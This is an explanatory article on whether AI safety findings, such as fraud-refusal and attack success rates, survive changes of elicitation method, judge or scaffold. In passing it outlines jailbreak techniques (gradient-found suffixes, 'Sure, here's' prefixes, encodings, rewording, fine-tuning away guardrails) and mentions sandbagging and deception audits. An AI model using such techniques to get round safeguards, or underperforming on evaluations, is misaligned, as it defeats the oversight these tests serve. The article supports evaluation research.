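# Whether AI safety findings hold across different elicitation methods

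## Safety findings and the methods that produce them

A safety finding is a claim about an AI model's behaviour or abilities that bears on harm, together with the evidence for it. One example is the claim that a model refuses to help with fraud. Most of the models studied are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. What such a model does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can read a model's habits and skills directly from its weights, so someone usually has to make the model do something and record the result. An elicitation method is the procedure used to draw out the behaviour or ability.

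AI companies, government institutes and academic groups all produce safety findings, and companies rely on them when deciding whether to release a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many of the measurements are proxies, because nobody carries out a biological attack to learn whether a model would help with one. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, found no single safety protocol that evaluators had applied consistently across ten leading models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's abilities that omits how the tester elicited them is only a claim about a testing configuration. A finding is more than that if it still holds when the method changes, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

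### One refusal, seven methods

Researchers have used several methods to test whether AI models refuse to help with fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, studied three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive so that an employee transfers money.

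The simplest method is to make a harmful request directly. For example, a tester asks the model for a message in which a chief executive orders a clerk to pay an invoice today, tells the model that the purpose is fraud, and records whether it refuses. Because a model's replies are partly random, one reply is weak evidence, and Mai and colleagues ran each of their evaluations five times. Repeating the request gives a refusal rate for it. Mai and colleagues caution that refusal of a specific prompt gives incomplete information about what the model could do.

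A tester can reword a question to seek the same material. Mai and colleagues wrote two versions of every request, one that stated the criminal intent and one that gave an innocent purpose, such as research for a security presentation. They also spread each crime over a conversation of twelve fixed prompts, two for each of six stages, from planning to evading detection and reaching more victims. The method produces a comparison of refusal rates, which is hard to interpret because a model that helps with the "security presentation" may have failed to detect a fraud, or it may have given a reasonable answer to a request that most people would make honestly.

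A multiple-choice item asks the model to pick from a short list of options instead of writing an open reply. For example, the tester describes a user who wants a love letter that will persuade a widow to send money, and asks the model whether it would write the letter, decline, or ask what it is for. Scoring is easy because the reply is just A, B or C. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, group such items with other short descriptions of hypothetical scenarios. The test records which option the model selects for the described situation, but the model never writes the love letter itself.

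A task with tools does produce actions, which the tester records in a log. The tester places the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, splits its tasks or feeds its outputs back to it. In a fraud test, the scaffold might supply a simulated mailbox, a customer list and an instruction to recover overdue payments, in a setting where the quickest way to do so is to pose as the customer's bank. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses this kind of set-up to study what models would do with dangerous tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young stress that the input differs too. A questionnaire states the decisive facts outright, whereas an agent (a model in a scaffold, acting over many steps) often has to infer them from scattered messages and files, and may even have to work out that a fraud is under way.

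In an attacker's search, the tester looks for a request that works instead of sampling typical requests. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a model fails, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe many jailbreaks as transformations in which the attacker turns a harmful request P into a new request P′, perhaps by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or by writing the request in a computer encoding. An attacker can also develop the transformation on one model and apply it to another. One working example is enough to show that the refusal can fail, and the search also yields a success rate.

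Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. The tester might train the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing, then repeat the fraud requests. Mai and colleagues included two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that had already been fine-tuned to remove their safety guardrails. This method provides evidence about the skills and knowledge that refusals had hidden, but much less about how the original model ordinarily behaves, because fine-tuning produces a different model.

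In the remaining method, a tester examines internal activations, the numbers the network computes between receiving a request and replying. The tester could record the activations for many requests, some fraudulent and some innocent, and train a small classifier, known as a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new requests, the activations contain information about fraud, whatever the network replies. The probe produces a score, and testers still have to show that this score predicts refusal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are sceptical on this point and hold that practically all useful safety assessments at present are behavioural.

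These methods require very different levels of access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. With black-box access, the tester can send requests and see outputs. Grey-box access also lets the tester see a limited part of the model's internals and fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives the tester access to everything, including the gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output.

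| Method | What the tester changes | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The request only | Black-box |
| Reworded question | The wording, or the course of the conversation | Black-box |
| Multiple-choice item | The wording and the form of the answer | Black-box; grey-box to read the probability of each option |
| Task with tools | The surrounding software | Black-box, plus a scaffold and a simulated environment |
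| Attacker's search | The input, over many attempts | Black-box for trial and error; white-box for searches that use gradients |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Grey-box for custom data; white-box for a custom training objective |
| Reading of activations | Nothing in the model | Grey-box for a limited view; white-box for a full one |

Outside evaluators often receive only black-box access, according to Charnock and colleagues, so they cannot fine-tune a model or read its activations unless its weights are public. A developer can partly compensate by letting evaluators query a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests.

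### Capability and propensity

A safety finding can be about a model's capability, meaning what it can do when made to try, or its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nobody forces the outcome. "This model could not help a fraudster much" is a claim about capability, while "this model refuses to help with fraud" is a claim about propensity. A model may be able to write a convincing scam but rarely do so.

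Capabilities and propensities call for different elicitation. For a capability, the tester wants the model's best effort and may keep adjusting the prompt, tools and settings until performance stops improving. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the same model could do with a good one, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' evaluation bodies. The same persistence would spoil the measurement of a propensity. A tester who rewrites a request forty times and reports the one version that produced a scam has shown that the model can write a scam, and perhaps that an attacker could obtain it, but not what the model does with ordinary users. Measuring that requires averaging over a sample of situations that resemble ordinary use.

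There is a mathematical difference as well. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in the theory of human testing. If θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of an item and a the sharpness with which the item separates strong from weak, then

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

At θ = b the chance of success is one half, and it only rises from there. More ability never hurts. Many propensities behave otherwise, since both too little and too much can lead to failure. So they give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two such curves:

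P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The factor A scales the hill-shaped result so that its peak, midway between the limits, equals 1. As u goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the capability formula.

When a user openly asks for a scam, a model cannot be too cautious, so the request can only test for too little caution. A bank's request for a sample scam email to train its staff can also test for too much, because a very cautious model would fail by refusing. A test made up entirely of criminal requests would therefore give full marks to a model that refuses everything. That may be acceptable if the finding is only about refusal, but it is a poor basis for saying that the model recognises fraud.

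Ability and propensity can also each distort a test of the other. A refusal hides what the model can do, and a clumsy scam letter may look like reluctance when the model simply writes badly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues dealt with the second problem by building propensity tests from easy items, so that lack of skill would rarely decide the outcome.

### Attack success rate and the judge

Before responses can support a finding, a judge has to label each one as safe or unsafe. The judge can be a person, a rule or a model. Chouldechova and colleagues write it as a function J that takes a response and the request that prompted it, and returns 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. The attack success rate is then the share of harmful requests that produce a harmful answer under a stated attack and number of attempts.

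*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes four common kinds of judge: a rule that looks for refusal phrases, a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, a language model with written instructions, and a human annotator. In the paper's example, an attacker asked a model for fake news, and the model wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. The phrase rule counts this as a successful attack because the response contains no refusal phrase, but a human may well judge the text harmless.

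Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester collects 100 answers to requests for scam letters. Sixty are plain refusals. Twenty-five contain no refusal but are useless to a criminal, because they are general remarks or letters too absurd to fool anyone. Fifteen are usable scam letters, and five of those open with "I'm sorry". A judge that searches for refusal phrases counts the 25 useless answers and 10 of the usable letters, which gives a rate of 35%. A judge that checks whether the letter could deceive a victim gives a rate of 15%. Either standard is defensible for the useless answers, but the phrase rule is wrong to treat the five letters that open with "I'm sorry" as refusals.

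The measured rate of harmful help can also depend on the grading scale. Mai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade every response on two six-level scales, after checking its grades against those of human experts. One scale measured whether the response gave the criminal ready-to-use material, and the other whether it gathered information better than a web search would. If level three and above counts as help, the models helped in 11.5% of cases on the first scale and 32.5% on the second. The two lowest levels combine refusals with answers that offered only generic material, so neither figure shows whether the models were unwilling or unable to help. Wan and colleagues found that the choice of judge can even change which of two models looks more vulnerable.

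The number of attempts matters just as much. If a request succeeds once in a hundred tries, and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred of them has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Both 1% and 63% are correct rates for the same model and request. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want every rate tied to a threat model that specifies what counts as success, the population of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They also distinguish the judge's labels, which a tester uses as a proxy, from the standard the tester wants to measure, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response broke a stated policy.

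### Under-elicitation

Under-elicitation occurs when a test does too little to draw out a model's abilities, making the model look less capable or less dangerous than it is. This can happen because a success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure does not show that it lacks one. A model that does not produce a usable scam letter may be unable to write one, but it may also have refused, received a badly worded prompt, lacked a necessary tool, or had too few attempts. It may even be deliberately performing below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

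Elicitation techniques can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to research cited in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The techniques it lists include prompts that encourage step-by-step planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's own capability result as a lower bound, since an outsider with better software or more computing power may get better performance from the same model.

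How hard a tester should try to elicit a behaviour depends on whom the finding is supposed to cover. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation and to match the abilities of likely misusers. An organised group might fine-tune a model, but a lone scammer with no technical skill probably would not. Mai and colleagues limit their own finding to attacks without advanced jailbreaking, in which the models gave minimal actionable help with fraud. These attacks represented low-effort criminals, so the finding does not cover expert attackers.

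More effort can also make results misleading. A tester who fine-tunes a model on fraud manuals may end up measuring what the model learned from them. A tester who tunes a prompt on the same questions used for scoring will overstate what the model can do on new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this reuse of questions among the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, a larger set for tuning, and a final set that the evaluator does not look at until tuning is over.

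## What it means for a finding to hold under another method

A safety finding is robust if it stays true, within a stated margin, under a structurally different elicitation method. Suppose the finding concerns a quantity Q, such as the share of fraud requests that a model helps with on the first attempt. If two methods estimate Q as Q₁ and Q₂, the finding is robust across them when |Q₁ − Q₂| ≤ δ, allowing for sampling error, where δ is a margin that the tester fixed in advance. Both methods must estimate the same Q, which is hard to arrange.

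The idea is older than AI. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, described how scientists use several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, calls a result robust to the extent that numerous, diverse means detect it, and mentions mesosomes as a result that failed this test. These bag-shaped structures showed up in early electron micrographs of bacteria, but only with some ways of preparing the sample, so biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. Repeating the original procedure would not have exposed the error.

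"Structurally different" is meant to exclude small changes. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting AI evaluations, includes a question about whether results remain stable under reasonable variations, such as different prompt templates, random seeds, output limits or judges. A finding about refusals could hold under all of these variations even if every test was a direct question in a chat window. The line between a variation and a new method isn't sharp, so researchers who claim a finding is robust have to say which methods the claim covers.

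A claim that a finding holds also has to state the margin, δ, within which the two results count as the same. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, had independent analysts reanalyse the data behind 100 published claims. Only 34% of the new results fell within a narrow tolerance of the original effect size, but 57% fell within a tolerance four times as wide, and 74% of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion. These figures show how much the answer can depend on δ, but they do not predict how often AI findings will hold, because the analysts changed only the statistical analysis.

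### Repeatability, generalisation and resistance to attack

Repeatability means getting the same result from the same method. In the international vocabulary of measurement, JCGM's entry *repeatability condition of measurement* lists conditions that include the same procedure, operators, measuring system and location, over a short period. JCGM uses "reproducibility" when these differ, possibly including the procedure, and asks for a statement of what changed and what did not.

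A finding can be repeatable without being robust, as an audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) measured how often the model avoided deceiving a user in conversation. With Grok-4.3 playing the user in 120 scenarios and GPT-5.5 judging the transcripts, the compliance rate was 82%. Running the conversations again gave 82% to 87%. Having GPT-5.5 play the user pushed the rate above 90%, and changing the judge on identical transcripts gave rates from 80% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 95% (Grok-4.3). The finding is therefore repeatable to within about five points, but it is not robust to within that margin when the simulated user or the judge changes, even though both changes are modest.

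Judges can also reach similar totals while disagreeing on individual transcripts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differed by only two points overall but disagreed on 26 of the 120 transcripts. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions under user pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual lapses.

Generalisation is about whether a finding holds in new situations. A tester who measured refusals of fraud requests in English might use the same method on requests in Portuguese and get a different rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. A new method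 often brings new situations, because a task with tools gives the model different text from a question. If the result changes, the tester has to work out whether the new method or the new situation caused it.

Many authors, including Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, use "robustness" to mean a model's ability to stay safe despite adversarial inputs, rather than a finding's ability to hold under another method. A finding that a model is easy to jailbreak can be robust even though the model is not. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues tested GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of characters to add to a harmful request, on the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Minor differences in implementation moved the success rate between 71% and 85%, and leaving out the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation)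 lowered it to 47%. The finding that the attack works on this model held under all of these changes, but the exact success rate did not.

### What a second method can settle

Whether a second result confirms or refutes a finding depends on the logical form of the claim.

| Form of claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "It can" | One genuine success by any method | Only an error in every reported success, plus strong evidence of inability |
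| "It does so at rate r" | A similar estimate of the same rate | A clearly different estimate of the same rate |
| "It will not under any input" | No finite set of tests; failed searches add support | One genuine success by any method |
| "Model A is safer than model B" | The same order, by a gap larger than the effect of the method | The opposite order under the same threat model |

The claim that a model can do something is the easiest to establish. If one method gets a usable scam letter out of a model, it does not matter if five others fail. A second method can still help check that the success was real. In Kaur's model, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports a false success. If ε is 5%, the odds rise twentyfold. A second judge, or an expert who examines the letter, can reduce ε.

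"It will not," by contrast, is true only if every method fails, including methods that nobody has invented. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, and that no finite set of tests can provide complete assurance when the possible inputs are effectively unlimited. Testers can usually support only a narrower claim, for instance that attackers with black-box access and 1,000 attempts per request succeed less than 1% of the time. Because this claim is about a rate, a single success does not refute it.

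When a claim is about a failure rate, one failure can even count in the model's favour. If a test has 520 prompts and the two hypotheses are that the model fails 1% of the time or 0.5% of the time, the 1% hypothesis predicts about five failures. By Kaur's formula, observing just one lowers the odds of the 1% hypothesis against the 0.5% hypothesis by a factor of roughly seven.

A rate also depends on which queries it is measured over. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely on pass-or-fail proportions, which measure resistance to specific prompts. They multiplied the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, answered 4.9% of hateful or toxic requests, but these made up only 0.14% of real queries, so its estimated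 rate across all real queries was about 0.007%, or 7 in 100,000.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparative claims, such as "at least as safe as the previous version", when nobody can quantify absolute safety. Measurement errors cancel out of such a comparison only if they affect both models equally, and often they do not. When Fogliato and colleagues audited three models, GPT-5.5 as judge put itself ahead of Opus 4.7, 82% to 64%, while Opus 4.7, judging the same transcripts, put itself ahead, 97% to 80%. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found across 53 models that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often rank models quite differently.

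The choice of attack can also reverse which of two models looks more vulnerable. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks on two older models, allowing each attack 1,000 attempts per request. ADV-LLM, which generates strings to add to a request, succeeded on 75% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini and on all of them against Llama-3.1-8B. Jailbreak-R1, which rewrites the request, succeeded on 98% against GPT-4.1-mini and 93% against Llama-3.1-8B under one of the two judges. The gap under ADV-LLM is probably so large because its developers had trained the version in this test on an earlier Llama model. Fogliato and colleagues reasonably suggest that a gap between models should not be decisive if it is smaller than the shift that a defensible change of method produces.

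### Rates that estimate different things

Two methods can give very different attack success rates without either being wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the rate from the quantity it estimates, called the estimand. The estimand depends on the threat model (the success criterion, the requests and the attacker's conditions) and on how the tester combines attempts, for example by counting a request as a success if any of its attempts works. Comparing rates that have different estimands is like comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

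The paper that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack compared it with GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. For its own attack, it drew eight responses under each of 49 model settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the one to be judged. For GCG, it ran 500 optimisation steps but drew only one response. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. So the 89% plausibly measures how often at least one of 392 responses works, and the 31% how often a single response does.

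Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent each unmodified harmful request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes replies highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

How the difference between 89% and 31% affects a safety finding depends on what the finding claims. The difference does not refute the finding that GCG succeeds on about a third of requests when it gets one response. Either figure refutes the claim that the model never complies with a harmful request, if at least one of the successes is genuine.

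Rates can also differ when the estimand is the same, because judges make mistakes. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

expected measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Suppose two models both have α = 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe, but the whole difference comes from the judge.

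Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their argument to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since it does not estimate a rate. The argument seems right for rates, but a developer could use it as an excuse to dismiss almost any unwelcome result as an estimate of something else. The best protection against this is to state the threat model before anyone runs the second method.

### What clean tests can show

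A tester who finds no failures has learned something, and the amount is calculable. Let H be the hypothesis that a model fails in a share p of situations, and let t be the probability that the test detects a failure when one occurs. Each trial then reveals a failure with probability pt and is clean with probability 1 − pt. If the model never fails, every trial is clean. So n independent clean trials multiply the odds of H, relative to the hypothesis of no failures, by (1 − pt)ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives

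n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − pt)) ≈ ln 2 / (pt),

because −ln(1 − x) is close to x when x is small. For p = 0.01 and t = 0.5, halving the odds takes about 138 trials. For p = 0.0001 it takes about 13,900. Someone who began with even odds would still give H a probability of one third.

Kaur gets almost identical figures, 138 and 13,862, when comparing a harm rate p with a rate half as large. The 0.5 there is the ratio r of the two rates, not a detection rate. The approximate formula is n ≈ ln 2 / (p(1 − r)), which matches the one above only because t and 1 − r are both 0.5. Kaur also gives a general version, in which n clean trials multiply the odds by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ, where q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities that the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. Setting q₁ = pt and q₀ = 0 recovers the derivation above. A tester who wants to distinguish p from p/2 and also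 misses half of all failures needs about 277 trials at p = 0.01.

Halving the odds is a low standard. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. To distinguish p from p/2, this regulator needs 915 clean trials at p = 0.01 and 92,097 at p = 0.0001.

All of these numbers rest on assumptions that are easy to violate:

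- The trials are independent. If prompts come in families of ten paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a family, Kaur's approximate correction raises 138 trials to about 262. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each responding to the last reply, has run one trial.
- The trials come from the situations that the claim covers. Clean results on one distribution of inputs put no limit on the failure rate under another unless something links the two.
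- The tester knows t. Estimating it requires a positive control, meaning a reference model that is known to have the behaviour. Zero failures in 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of detected failures. If the test misses half of them, the bound on actual failures is about 1.15%.
- The model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

The result also applies only to the chosen p. The 138 clean trials that halve the odds of a 1% failure rate reduce the odds of a 0.01% rate by less than 1%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this by estimating how likely each query is to elicit the behaviour and extrapolating the largest of those probabilities, for example from 1,000 test queries to 100,000 in deployment. Feng and colleagues similarly used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage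 points. These forecasts can save many trials, but they predict the results of more trials with the same method. Feng and colleagues describe their fitted values as properties of the chosen requests under a specified attack, model and judge.

If a method never triggers a failure, t is zero and (1 − pt)ⁿ is 1 for every n, so no number of clean trials changes the odds that the model has the failure. Suppose a model sends customers' data to a fraudster only when it has a mailbox and a long list of tasks to finish. A multiple-choice test cannot trigger that behaviour, so even ten thousand clean items provide no evidence about it. If a test with a simulated mailbox triggers the failure in 1% of runs and half of those cases show up in the log, about 138 clean runs would halve the odds. When two methods can both trigger a failure, how much their clean results add to each other depends on whether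 their errors are independent.

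## Changing the wording, the answer format and the surrounding software

A tester can check a safety finding by rewording the request, asking for a different form of answer, or placing the model inside a scaffold. These are among the easiest checks, and none involves attacking the model or altering its weights. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tried rewording on five models. On average, it had little effect on how often the models helped with harmful requests, but it considerably changed which ones they helped with.

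### One request in five wordings

Zhou and colleagues took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. They put each request into five forms:

- the standard English wording
- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese and back
- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese
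- an indirect or hypothetical question

All the texts were prepared in advance so that every model received the same ones. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer contained material that would help someone carry out the harmful act.

The five models gave harmful help on an average of 12.4% of requests in the standard wording, and between 7.9% and 12.5% in the other four forms. Zhou and colleagues compared each of these forms with the standard wording for each model, and only six of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Five were reductions, and the sixth was an increase for GPT-4o-mini, from 7.6% in English to 13.5% in Chinese. These tests could easily have missed smaller effects, because few requests switched between safe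 and unsafe responses in any one comparison.

The rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within five percentage points of their original values under all four rewordings, while those for the other three models changed by more than that under at least one. DeepSeek-V3's rate changed the most, falling from 18.9% to 6.8% when the request was reworded as an indirect question. Some of that fall was probably because the indirect questions were milder. The judge rated the harmful intent as intact in only 82.4% of them, compared with 92% to 94% for the other rewordings.

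Results for individual requests were less stable. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the 370 requests got a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe response in at least one of the other four. The union of failures is every request that failed in at least one of the five wordings, so it includes these requests and those that failed in the standard wording.

The size of the union depends on how much the failures overlap. Suppose each of five wordings fails on 10 out of 100 requests. If the same ten fail every time, the union is 10%, and if no request fails twice, it is 50%. If a failure in one wording makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the union is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. For failure rates p₁ to p₅, the general formula is

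union if independent = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

The last column of the table applies this formula to the rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for each wording.

| Model | Standard wording | Worst single wording | Union of all five | Union if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 53% |
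| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 58% |

The union exceeds the worst single wording by 3.3 to 12.9 points because different requests fail in different wordings. It is still well below the figure expected if failures were independent, because a model that answers a request in one wording is more likely to answer it in another. Some requests are probably easier to get answered in any wording. Three of the four rewordings also came from the same translation system and may share its quirks. The indirect questions, which a language model wrote, added between 1.1 and 4.6 points of new failures on their own, so the translation system does not explain all of the results.

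On average, testing with one wording reveals 53% of the failures found across all five, and testing with three reveals 85%. Zhou and colleagues point out that these figures describe only their five wordings, which are not a sample from any defined population. A sixth might well reveal more failures.

The standard wording does underestimate, as the paper's title says, how many harmful requests a user could get answered by trying all five wordings, because a model that refuses a request in one wording may answer it in another. But it doesn't underestimate the average rate of harmful help, which is 10.9% over all five wordings, slightly below the 12.4% for the standard wording. Rewording also changed the responses to harmless requests. Of 250 that a model ought to answer, between 6% and 18% got an answer in the standard wording and a refusal in another.

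### Unstable models or rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. Many benchmarks score answers with a fixed rule, such as searching for an expected phrase or comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. A new template can lead a model to express a correct answer in a way that the rule misses, which lowers the score even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

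Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with twelve templates for each question. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when a rule scored answers by comparing option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between rankings of the same four models under different templates also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where rule-based scoring could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods were about equally stable.

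Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers. The marking was the same under all twelve templates on 73% of questions, which they present as evidence of stability. On the other 27%, whether the model was marked right depended on the template, and this share rose to 48% on a set of very hard science questions. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern of steady averages with a sizeable minority of unstable items. Better scoring made the averages much more stable, but individual answers still varied with the template.

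The objection only weakly challenges the rewording results, because Zhou and colleagues didn't score them rigidly. They tried a phrase-matching rule, but it labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe, so rigid scoring would have hidden most of the failures. They also checked their judge against a human annotator on 185 responses. Cohen's kappa for agreement on unsafe answers was 0.86 overall and at least 0.81 in each language (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

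GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 each received 370 requests in the standard wording five times, at the setting that makes replies least random. No request went from safe to unsafe on either model, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording. Rewording the requests had produced new failures on 9.2% of them for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3, so random variation in the replies or the judging is unlikely to explain these two models' failures.

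The case is weaker for the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap, because they had no repeat runs. Zhou and colleagues also argue that five random draws would have produced a much larger union than they observed, but this assumes that the draws are independent. If each request had its own fixed chance of failing, five repeats of a single wording would also give a union above the single-run rate and below the figure expected from independent draws, so the evidence against randomness comes from the repeat runs.

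Repeat runs cannot reveal judging errors that depend on the wording, such as a tendency to misread Chinese answers. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and the errors fall on different requests in different wordings. The four rewordings would then add about four percentage points of false failures to the share of requests that fail under at least one wording. One annotator labelled 185 responses, which is too few to rule out a 1% error rate. Such errors could account for most of the new failures on Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.4%) but less than half of those on GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini result was also checked with repeat runs, so it is the most secure of the five.

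A model might also respond differently because it doesn't recognise the reworded request as harmful. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking 25 models to state the intent behind a prompt and, separately, to respond to it. In the 2,335 pairs where a model identified the intent of both a vague wording and a more specific one, models refused the specific wording 17.5 percentage points less often, so recognising the intent was evidently not enough to keep the response the same. The size of the effect is uncertain, because language models assigned the labels and matched the human consensus on refusals only 77% of the time.

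### A scaffold that removed the answer options

Changing the answer format usually means changing the scoring too, which makes the results harder to interpret. Gringras (2026) came to this problem indirectly in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, starting from the question of whether safety scores measured on a bare model still hold when the model works inside a scaffold.

Gringras tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the same items in four configurations. In the first, it received the item directly. The second let it reason in steps with a few simple tools. In the third, another copy of the model criticised its draft. The fourth, called map-reduce, split the item into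 sub-questions, sent each to a separate copy of the model, and used a final model call to combine the answers.

The experiment produced 62,808 responses. A revised analysis from October 2026 uses 60,112 of them and excludes, among others, 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini. Before collecting data, Gringras set a margin of two percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning and the critic each lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points, which was within the margin, so the score held for both. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

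In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an informal account of the project, Gringras describes accidentally finding another explanation for why a common kind of scaffold seemed to make models less safe. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and tracing what each copy of the model received showed that the splitting step was discarding the answer options. In a trace of 150 items, the options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step but in at most five of the inputs at any worker position. A worker might therefore receive a question about a common misconception without the options and write a free-form reply. The final call, which received the options, then had to turn such replies into a letter.

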